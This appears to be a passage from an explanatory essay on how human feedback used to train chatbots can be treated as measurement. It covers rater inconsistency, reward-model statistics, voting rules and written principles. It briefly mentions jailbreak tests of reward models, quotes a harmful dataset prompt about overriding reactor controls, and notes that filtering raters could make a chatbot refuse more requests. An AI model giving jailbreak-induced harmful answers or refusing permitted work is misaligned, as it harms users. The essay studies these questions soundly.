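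Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. Differences in how police forces record crimes could also explain some of the variation. In a model that accounted for many features of each crime, the association between race and arrest changed direction depending on which crimes the researchers included. A developer therefore can't correct the label with a single detection rate for each racial group.

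All of this is a measurement problem, but the dispute may never be settled because the facts needed to settle it may be impossible to get. The FBI data include only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 Americans reported only about two in five violent victimisations. Surveys that ask people about their own offences reach some of the rest, but they have mostly covered young people in a few places.

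If a court knew every offence each defendant had committed and would commit if released, it would still have to decide which offences to count. About 77% of the incidents in the FBI data were simple assaults, the least serious of the five types, and fewer than 0.3% were murders or non-negligent manslaughter. A model that predicted "any violent offence" would therefore mostly predict simple assault. A judge who worried mainly about killings would want a different label.

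People would also disagree about whether courts should take away someone's liberty because of a prediction. Some object to risk scores because courts may detain people who would have done nothing wrong, and perfect foresight would remove that objection. Others think courts should punish people only for what they have already done. If asked which label they would choose with perfect information, they would say that sentences shouldn't depend on a prediction at all.

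Correcting the arrest data would help show why some critics object to the scores. If developers adjusted for the low arrest rate in Memphis, scores there would rise, and most of the people affected would probably be Black. A critic whose only complaint was that arrests mismeasure offending should welcome the change. A critic who still objected might doubt the correction, but if they would object even with perfect records, their objection is to what courts do with the scores.

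## What goes wrong when human feedback is treated as a measurement?

Treating people's ratings of a chatbot's answers as measurements assumes that each rater already has a preference and that the rating records it. Developers often have nothing to check the ratings against, because the ratings are their main evidence of what people prefer. A court, by contrast, could in principle check an arrest record against what the defendant did.

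### How ratings become a training signal

Companies train chatbots on human feedback in roughly three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. (Some projects ask for a score for a single answer instead.)
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. Developers adjust the chatbot until its answers get high scores from the reward model.

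For the second step, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the chances. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

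The formula assumes that each answer has one score that holds for everybody, so any disagreement between raters is due to chance. It also assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores, not on who is rating, which answer came first or how the question was worded. It can't represent a rater who has no view. If 73% of choices favour A, the formula gives the same scores whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 73% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B.

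Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. Suppose raters flip a coin in 20% of comparisons. An answer that would have won 88% of the time now wins 80% of the time, and the gap in scores shrinks from 2 to about 1.4, but the better answer still scores higher. Systematic errors are worse, as they were for the hospital. If raters tend to choose the longer answer regardless of its content, the reward model will give points for length and the chatbot will learn to write more.

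### The same rater, different scores

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters have stable preferences. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training.) It used two public datasets: PRISM, in which people talked to chatbots and scored the answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them. The paper compared similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

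Both figures include many reasonable ratings. The researchers matched PRISM pairs by prompt, and the chatbot had given the same answer in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other pairs, a rater could reasonably give the two different answers different scores. In an appendix, the researchers report a much higher rate of inconsistency, 54.9%, in a larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, but they matched those by prompt too.

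The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of them differed in real harm. For example, one prompt asked what makes children under 12 trust a stranger online, and its partner asked the same about teenagers. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater's score was more than 15 points higher for the prompt that the researchers considered worse. The paper's appendix counts these ratings as consistent.

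The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers thought the prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. About 29% of these paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters may have disagreed, since their average score was 80 for the first reactor prompt and 65 for the second.

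Side-by-side comparisons may also be steadier than these scores. A rater in a generous mood might add 20 points to both answers, which would look inconsistent on a 100-point scale but leave the difference unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two answers is sometimes a more direct task. Most widely used datasets don't include repeat ratings of the same item by the same person, so nobody can run the consistency check on them.

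### Four kinds of response

To find out why scores changed, the researchers examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model. They sorted these into four types and proposed a remedy for each.

| Type | Example | Cases | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but has to answer | The chatbot replies to "Hello" with a greeting and gets 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave the rating out or give it less weight |
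| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out | The chatbot declines to say whether Kanye West is a good role model and gets 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret the rating with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads the answer or the task | The chatbot repeats the question word for word and gets 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
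| Genuine preference, though perhaps not a settled one | The chatbot agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person and gets 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it, and represent people who differ |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated the same political question months later. Their answers varied because they had never had an opinion on the question, not because their opinion had changed.

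Distinguishing the types is useful because a single correction for noise would treat them all alike. Averaging more ratings of a greeting is harmless but pointless. For the Kanye West answer, averaging mixes two defensible judgements, that it was balanced and that it was evasive, in proportions that may depend on what the raters had just read.

The counts are much less useful. The researchers classified only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% they call non-attitudes isn't an estimate of how common non-attitudes are. They also report that every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar small talk was a non-attitude, which they take as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But they classified ratings as non-attitudes partly because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about such content, so this result was close to guaranteed. Some of these ratings may have had a reason,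 because PRISM's raters scored answers within whole conversations. Someone who had just received bad investment advice might reasonably give a low score to "You're welcome!"

A perfectly consistent rater can still measure the wrong thing. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. All three would pass every repeat test, but their ratings would lack measurement invariance because each rater is measuring something different. Ghafouri and colleagues say that detecting this requires other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the question.

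Basic checks are cheap. On a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. The researchers recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that raters don't just remember their first answer. They also suggest letting raters say they are unsure.

### Whose ratings survive the filter?

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers needed another way to measure each rater's consistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated

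inconsistency ratio = (variance of a rater's scores within a theme) / (average variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random)

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers split the raters at the median and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. They then simulated votes by five raters at a time, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

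According to the appendix, the majority changed on 17 prompts when only the consistent half of the raters voted and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did, compared with votes drawn from all raters. The 18.6% may combine the two, since their total of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority on only about 11% of prompts. The researchers don't compare this with removing half the raters at random, which would also flip some close votes.

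A larger problem is that a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean a rater is consistent. One rater might give 100 to every prompt that mentions self-harm. Another might give 20 to a prompt from someone who wants to know the risks in order to avoid them, and 90 to a prompt from someone who wants encouragement. The second rater has the higher ratio but has arguably read the prompts more carefully. When the researchers compared pairs of prompts, they too expected raters to distinguish between requests on the same theme.

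Raters who score everything near 100 raise a related worry. On the 15-point test they look consistent for that reason alone, because someone who only uses scores from 90 to 100 can never be 15 points apart. The ratio mostly avoids this. Both of its variances shrink together, so such a rater gets a ratio of about 1 and looks random. (If every score is exactly 100, the ratio is zero divided by zero.)

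It doesn't help with raters who give top scores only on the most alarming themes. If scores range from 0 to 100 and average m, their variance can't exceed m × (100 − m), which is 2,500 when the average is 50 but only 900 when it is 90. These raters' scores therefore have little room to vary within those themes but can still vary a lot across all prompts. This could explain part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) the researchers found between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score.

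AI raters can also have trouble distinguishing between answers near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 language models score the same answers ten times each. The scores bunched near the top, which made it hard to tell good answers from better ones, and they still varied between runs.

The filter also affects whose judgement counts. It removes people who see less harm, so a chatbot trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests. It doesn't seem to exclude any particular demographic group, since age, sex, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency among 97 raters. Removing the lenient raters corrects an error if they were careless, but replaces one standard of harm with a stricter one if they were drawing finer distinctions. Asking them to rate the same prompts again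 would help to show which is true. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train any reward models on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Separating difficulty, habit and chance

Comparing raters with one another is easier than asking the same people twice, but it can't show by itself why they disagree. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated the reasons forecasters gave for their predictions. The raters' agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The forecasts could later be checked against events, so raters can disagree a lot even when the subject has a right answer.

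Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to divide up such disagreement. They split the error in a label into three parts:

- Item difficulty affects everyone. Several people may mark the claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" as unverifiable when it is false.
- Rater tendency stays with one person. Someone without medical knowledge may keep rejecting a true claim about vitamin D.
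- Momentary noise comes and goes. A tired rater may get a question about Venus wrong that he or she got right the day before.

The model then adds a personal term to the shared truth to allow for raters having different truths. If one person always calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, each may be applying their own standard correctly.

To test which version fits better, the team used a dataset on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations again, including their own, without knowing who had written them. This gives two definitions of error, and the table shows how much the rate of error varied between items and between raters under each. (The figures are standard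 deviations on the log-odds scale.)

| What counts as an error | Variation between items | Variation between raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| The rater later rejects his or her own label | 0.05 | 1.19 |

In these models, a typical rater disagreed with the consensus about 18% of the time but rejected their own labels only about 7% of the time. A developer who treated every minority label as a mistake would therefore probably be correcting many labels that the raters still stood by.

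For its main test, the team looked at who accepted whose labels. If there is one shared truth, acceptance should depend mostly on the item, because some items confuse everyone. If there are individual truths, acceptance should depend much more on who wrote the label and on the pair of people involved, since some pairs will see things the same way. The variances were 0.94 for items, 0.02 for label writers, 0.23 for pairs of people and 1.16 for judges.

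Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths fit better, but their results are mixed. Items accounted for about four times as much variance as pairings. Judges accounted for the most variance, but that may only show that some of the four were stricter than others about everybody's labels. The team says its test gives evidence of different truths but can't prove them, because two people who use the same bad shortcut might also agree regularly.

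Nobody has yet shown how this method performs on questions of value. The sentences in the dataset are ambiguous, but few people care deeply whether one follows from another. Personal standards might matter more on questions about politics or harm. Testing this would require many more than four raters, and they would have to go back and judge their own earlier ratings, which developers rarely ask them to do.

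### When more than one rating is reasonable

Sometimes a rater thinks that more than one rating would be right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when the form allows only one. Suppose 40 of 100 raters say a comment is toxic and 60 say it isn't. All 60 might think that "yes" would be wrong. Or 30 of them might think either answer is reasonable and have picked "no" only because they had to choose, so 70 people would accept "yes". The recorded answers are the same in both cases, and the researchers prove that no analysis of them can tell the cases apart, even if nobody makes a mistake.

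Guerdan and colleagues' remedy is to ask raters to select every option they consider reasonable. They tested it on choosing an AI judge, a language model that rates answers in place of people. Developers usually pick the judge that agrees best with human ratings. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, they found that judges chosen with single-answer ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with their method.

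An example in the paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows how much the missing information can matter. It compares models that flag toxic comments, and varies the share of people who chose another answer but would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. When the share was zero, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decision as the human raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. When it was 40%, Claude matched the raters on 42% of comments and Mistral on 100%. The dataset doesn't contain the real share because nobody asked the raters which other answers they would have accepted.

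Rules can be as ambiguous as comments. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. They agreed that the candidate had reached the right conclusion without naming the relevant section of the law. One thought this omission made the reasoning unusable, while the other two took off a few marks. The marking rules allow both readings, so the examiners could mark the answer again very carefully and still disagree.

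### Which feedback errors can developers repair?

One useful test for measurement error is whether raters would take back a rating on a second look. Someone who gave 47 to a chatbot that had merely repeated the question probably would. Developers can catch these mistakes with repeated questions and attention checks. They can reduce the effect of random choices by collecting more ratings or offering a "no preference" option, and cancel most of the effect of answer order by showing each answer first half the time. Asking raters to compare answers instead of scoring them already removes much of the difference between generous and severe raters. These are all ordinary measurement errors, and developers can correct or reduce them without deciding what a good answer is.

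The effects of wording are harder to correct. Developers could average a rater's ratings across several versions of a question, which works if the rater already has a settled view and each version distorts it a little. But if the rater forms a view while reading the question, there may be no earlier view to recover, and the average will depend on which versions the developers wrote.

Using AI judges doesn't avoid these problems, because developers usually validate the judges against human ratings. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out that those ratings often lack a common definition. In one popular benchmark for summaries, human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies gave AI judges other definitions of fluency or none, and scales that ended at 3, 10 or 100. AI judges can also have their own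 systematic errors. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge scored work from GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, but work from Claude models only 0.16 points higher.

Clearer instructions can resolve much disagreement, but whoever writes them has to decide what matters. The Thai examiners would probably agree if the rules said how many marks to deduct for not naming a law, but whoever set that number would be deciding how much it matters for a lawyer to cite the source. Developers could ask raters to score the Kanye West answer once for balance and once for how directly it answers the question. Both scores might be more consistent than the single rating, but the reward model still has to give the answer one score, so the developers would have to decide how much each quality counts.

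## What remains to be decided once feedback is accurate?

Even if every rater had a stable preference and reported it correctly, developers would still have to choose what to ask, whom to ask, how to combine conflicting answers, and whether to follow first reactions or considered judgement. Each of these choices can change what the chatbot learns when people disagree, though they matter little when everyone agrees.

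### Asking for a fact or a verdict

People can honestly give different answers to two questions that look equivalent. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four rules: a dress code, a school meals policy, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They then collected 2,000 images or text snippets for each rule and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them.

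One group said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if the person reported any of the features. The other group read the rule, said whether each item broke it, and picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled each item.

The factual labels produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The groups differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of meals. They differed on 63% of the meals that people found hardest to agree on. Telling the first group what the labels were for, such as judging clothes for an office or school, didn't close the gap.

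Some of the difference between people who knew the rule and people who didn't could come from the counting method, which flags an item if any one feature is reported. With three features to check, someone who wrongly reports each feature one time in ten will flag 27% of the items that have none of them. But people who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so the counting method can't explain the whole difference.

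Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who reach a verdict give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict might harm someone. This is the argument from inductive risk again, that the more harm a false accusation would do, the more certain a person should be before making it.

The difference carried over to models. Those trained on the factual labels flagged too many violations and predicted people's verdicts less accurately. Accuracy fell by about as much as when the team added random errors to 20–40% of the labels or threw away 50–95% of the data.

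Balagopalan and colleagues call this a measurement error, which is right if the system is supposed to reproduce people's verdicts. A landlord who wanted to apply the rule identically to everyone might prefer the factual labels, because people may not give every tenant the same benefit of the doubt. The researchers leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first or to start with a verdict. Better labelling wouldn't settle that choice, because both groups of labellers accurately answered the question they were asked.

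Chatbot developers face the same choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

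| What the raters were choosing | How often the model scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak above the safe one | How often it agreed with raters about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The more helpful answer | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| The less harmful answer | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Half of each | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The third model balances the two goals, but the balance depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the dataset contains. Someone who wanted a different balance could get it by changing the mixture of comparisons, without needing more accurate raters.

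### Whose preferences count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that helps American pupils apply to university. Perhaps 80% of its customers come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly improves the service for most customers but seriously harms the pupils who need the money.

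More ratings from the same customers would show more precisely what customers want, but not whether the company should have asked someone else. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on training AI raters, defines the true preference for an answer as the average preference across a population. If a share p of that population prefers the answer, an estimate from m randomly chosen people has variance p(1 − p)/m. When p is 60%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 people and half a point with 10,000. The formula applies only after the company has chosen which population to sample.

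Once the company has said whose preferences count, a skewed sample is a measurement error. If it wants to represent all American pupils, it can recruit more low-income pupils or give their ratings more weight. It still has to decide whether a pupil who might miss out on college should count the same as one who finds the information slightly annoying.

### How to combine conflicting answers

Suppose 60% of raters value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 5. Everyone always chooses the answer they value more. X wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model that developers use to turn choices into scores puts it ahead by

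ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The average values point the other way. X is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and Y is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2.0.

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't reveal that Y has the higher average value. If the 40% valued Y at 1 instead of 5, X would have the higher average, 0.6 to 0.4, but every comparison would turn out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, no method that relies only on comparisons can always rank answers by average value, even with unlimited data.

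They also prove that the standard method instead ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Adding a third answer, Z, which everyone values at 0.9, shows how this rule differs from others.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Comparisons won | Lowest value to anyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
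| X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 40% | 0 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.9 |

X wins the most comparisons, Y has the highest average, and Z is best for whoever does worst. The table already contains everyone's exact values, accurately reported, so better information can't settle the choice between the three. By the perfect-information test, this is a dispute about goals.

Some effects of the combining rule are plain faults, though. If we add to the earlier example a clumsy paraphrase of Y that everyone likes slightly less than Y, X still wins 60% of its comparisons. But Y now wins 40% against X and 100% against the paraphrase, or 70% on average, so the reward model ranks Y first. The top-ranked answer should not depend on how many paraphrases the system happened to generate.

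*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this problem and a proposed repair, which gives less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates. Developers then have to specify when two answers count as similar. The paper also describes a failure in which a reward model with limited flexibility ranks one answer above another, even though every rater prefers the second. A supporter of the measurement view can call both problems errors without taking sides between X, Y and Z.

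Many developers simplify the data before training by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's voting rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat. In the example with the paraphrase, this apparent data cleaning would reverse the result and put X first again, because X beats both of the others.

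*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of training on preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers meant to choose one. The example supports this, at least where people disagree.

Developers could choose a rule deliberately. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train a system to maximise average value, with or without a limit on the harm to any person or group, or to protect whoever is worst off. The method assumes that each person's values are a weighted sum of an answer's features. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies a stricter standard, which requires the outcome to be acceptable to every stakeholder. If everyone needed a value of at least 0.5, Z would qualify. So would a lottery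 that chose X seven times in ten and Y otherwise, which would be worth an average of 0.7 to the majority and 1.5 to the minority.

The rule can also affect whether people answer honestly. If developers maximise average value, the majority could claim that X is worth 4 to them, which would raise its average to 2.4, above Y's. The Borda count can reward misreporting too. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody gains by lying under a "random dictatorship", which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. In the example, it would choose X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, but never Z, the only answer that everyone finds reasonably good.

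### Measuring how much people care

Comparisons leave out how strongly people feel. Developers could ask for ratings to measure this, but people use rating scales differently. When raters in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) judged aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, each rater's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

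Developers could rescale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1. In the table, this would divide the minority's values by five. The averages would become 0.6 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0.61 for Z, so Y would fall from first place to last. Rescaling is a sensible correction if the minority just use bigger numbers, but it erases the relevant difference if they care more, and developers can't tell from the ratings which is true.

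Response times might help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers impressions of two options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. People with strong preferences get there sooner, so the minority in the example would choose faster than the majority. The paper proves that its method can recover the average preference from many anonymous people who each make one timed choice. The method worked in simulations and on data about choices between rewards received at different times.

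Using response times is an advance for the measurement view because it recovers information that the choices alone don't contain. But the method assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold. If some people are more cautious, their slowness will look like indifference. Nobody has tested the method on standard chatbot datasets, because they don't record response times.

Raters' mistakes can also show how much they care. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with their own values as the scores. The majority, whose values for X and Y differ by 1, would pick X 73% of the time. The minority, whose values differ by 5, would pick Y over 99% of the time. X would then win 44% of all comparisons, and the reward model would correctly give Y the higher score.

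*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average value developers can lose when they train on raters' comparisons. In its model, values run from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. Even so, if each person makes only one comparison, every training method achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average value for some populations.

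The standard method can do worse than this, especially when developers require the chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. An alternative called Nash learning trains a chatbot to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons with its strongest rival, and it nearly reaches the theoretical limit. These are all worst cases, and real populations may be easier to serve.

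Asking the same person more than once also helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough, under certain assumptions, to work out how preferences vary across the population. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeated comparisons developers need to rank AI models by average value, and notes that these can be difficult to get from any one user.

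Even knowing exactly how much people care wouldn't show that developers should maximise the average. The best-known argument for adding up values is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose society's preferences obey the usual axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual values.

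His theorem doesn't set the weights, which determine the winning option in the example. Y wins if everyone counts equally, Z wins if each member of the majority counts four times as much as each member of the minority, and X wins if each counts seven times as much. Most people would reject unequal weights if the values were on the same scale. But rescaling the minority's ratings has the same effect as cutting their weight to a fifth, and a developer might rescale them without thinking of it as a decision about whose interests matter.

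### First reactions or considered judgement

People can also disagree with themselves. A writer might always prefer a flattering review of her novel to a critical one when she first reads them, and always prefer the critical one after thinking for ten minutes. Both preferences are stable, and she reports both correctly. But a chatbot trained on her first reactions will behave differently from one trained on her later judgement.

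Developers often make this choice through how they set up the task. Ghafouri and colleagues note that time pressure encourages snap judgements. Using response times to measure the intensity of preferences could add to this effect, because it treats fast choices as strong preferences. A rater who takes time to weigh the question carefully would then influence the chatbot less.

Considered judgement depends on what people consider, even if it sounds like the better target. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a study in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they first had to estimate the chance that he had committed the act. In a 1974 study, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between gambles and then argued for one of the choices. Some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational. A developer who wants considered judgement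 has to decide which arguments raters will hear and how much time they will get to think.

The writer's behaviour alone can't show that her first reaction was a mistake or that reflection revealed what she really wanted, though both may be true.

### Separating goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function describes how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both.

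A rater who always picks the longer of two answers might like long answers and choose well. She might also want accurate answers but mistake length for accuracy, or want short answers and choose badly every time. All three explanations predict the same choices on every future pair, so collecting more of these choices can't show which is correct.

The general result has a short proof. For any behaviour and any reward function, one can define a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. An AI system can't avoid the risk of a large loss by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function compatible with everything it has seen.

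When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation. By this standard, three absurd explanations are among the best:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what he or she does, and always succeeds.
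- The person wants to do anything else, and always fails.

Any program that explains the behaviour must be able to reproduce it, and each of these explanations needs only a little code beyond that. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it also has to describe the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The researchers argue that it is longer but do not prove it.

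They prove that, for any reasonable programming language, simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. If all of the person's values are reversed, and the planner is also reversed so that it pursues the worst outcome instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

Yet people judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They hope that a small set of these "normative assumptions" would let an AI system infer the rest from data.

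Hardly anyone would dispute some of these assumptions. One is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the reversed explanations. Another is that people sometimes fail, which rules out the claim that everyone always does exactly what they want. The theorem shows that observers need an assumption from outside the behaviour, much as a hospital correcting a biased label needs a detection rate from outside its records. It doesn't show that inferring preferences always means ranking contested goods.

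Modest assumptions are enough to judge what some raters want. For example, a developer can tell a rater who picks long answers that one of them contains a false claim and see whether she changes her choice. If she does, most people would agree that she wanted accuracy. Asking raters whether they would take back a rating on a second look relies on a similar assumption, that the second look is a better guide to what they want.

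The case of the writer with two reviews is harder. Some people would say her wish for comfort distorts her judgement, while others would say comfort is a good thing to want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which judgements about rationality varied between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person. They sketch one way to build in shared assumptions but don't show that a small set of assumptions would settle cases like hers.

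### What feedback can be checked against

Hospitals can often use checks that don't depend on what a rater thinks is good for the patient. Blood tests can reveal undiagnosed diabetes, and if a model predicts deaths, researchers can count the deaths.

Feedback about values can often be checked only against more judgement. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) selects an AI judge for insights drawn from data visualisations. Four experienced people compared examples, and their answers were combined into a consensus ranking, which the paper calls a "pseudo ground-truth". The AI judge that agreed best with this ranking was chosen. The paper also reports how well the four people agreed with one another, which is useful, but four people with similar training can agree because they share a taste.

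*Judging with Confidence* treats the share of people who prefer an answer as the ground truth. That share is a proper reference standard for what those people prefer, but it can't show whether the answer is good for them or whether the chatbot should follow the majority.

The contrast with health care is only partial. No test measures health need directly, so the hospital researchers had to choose a standard, and they chose chronic conditions. Meanwhile, a lot of feedback on chatbots concerns things that developers can check. They can run two programs to see which one works, redo a calculation, or look up whether a cited court case exists. If a rater prefers the program that crashes, developers can conclude that she has probably made a mistake without needing a theory of value.

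According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, ordinary training on comparisons works well if the hidden differences between raters add the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer. The reward model will then rank answers by their average value. That condition could hold for raters who sometimes misread an answer, but not for the raters of X and Y, who want different things. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that feedback can measure stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other.

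Checkable tasks can still involve a choice of target. Two programs may pass every test while one is faster and the other is easier to read. Developers can measure speed exactly, but they have to decide how much speed to give up for readability.

### Do written principles remove the choice?

Developers can replace some human ratings with written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses it to compare answers. Developers then use those comparisons to train the chatbot. An AI judge may apply the principles more consistently than thousands of separate raters, so the method is partly an improvement in measurement.

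But somebody has to write the principles. Telling the chatbot to give the answer most people prefer leads to X, telling it to do the most good overall leads to Y, and telling it to find something that works for everyone leads to Z. Halpern and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that constitutional AI raises the same problem "one level up", because people have to agree on the principles and someone has to use discretion when those principles conflict.

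If a constitution's only instructions are to be helpful and avoid harm, the AI judge's ratings will set how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Those ratings will depend on the judge's training, which may have included other people's ratings. The developers would then have left the choice to a model without necessarily knowing what tradeoff would result.

Developers who give an AI judge written principles again have to choose what to ask it. They could have it list the forbidden features in an answer and then apply the rule automatically, or they could ask it directly whether the answer breaks the rule. In Balagopalan and colleagues' study, models trained on factual labels were stricter than people's verdicts. These were small classifiers, not language models reading a written rule, so an AI judge might not show the same gap. Developers could check by comparing the results of both methods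 with people's verdicts, but they would first have to decide to treat those verdicts as the standard.

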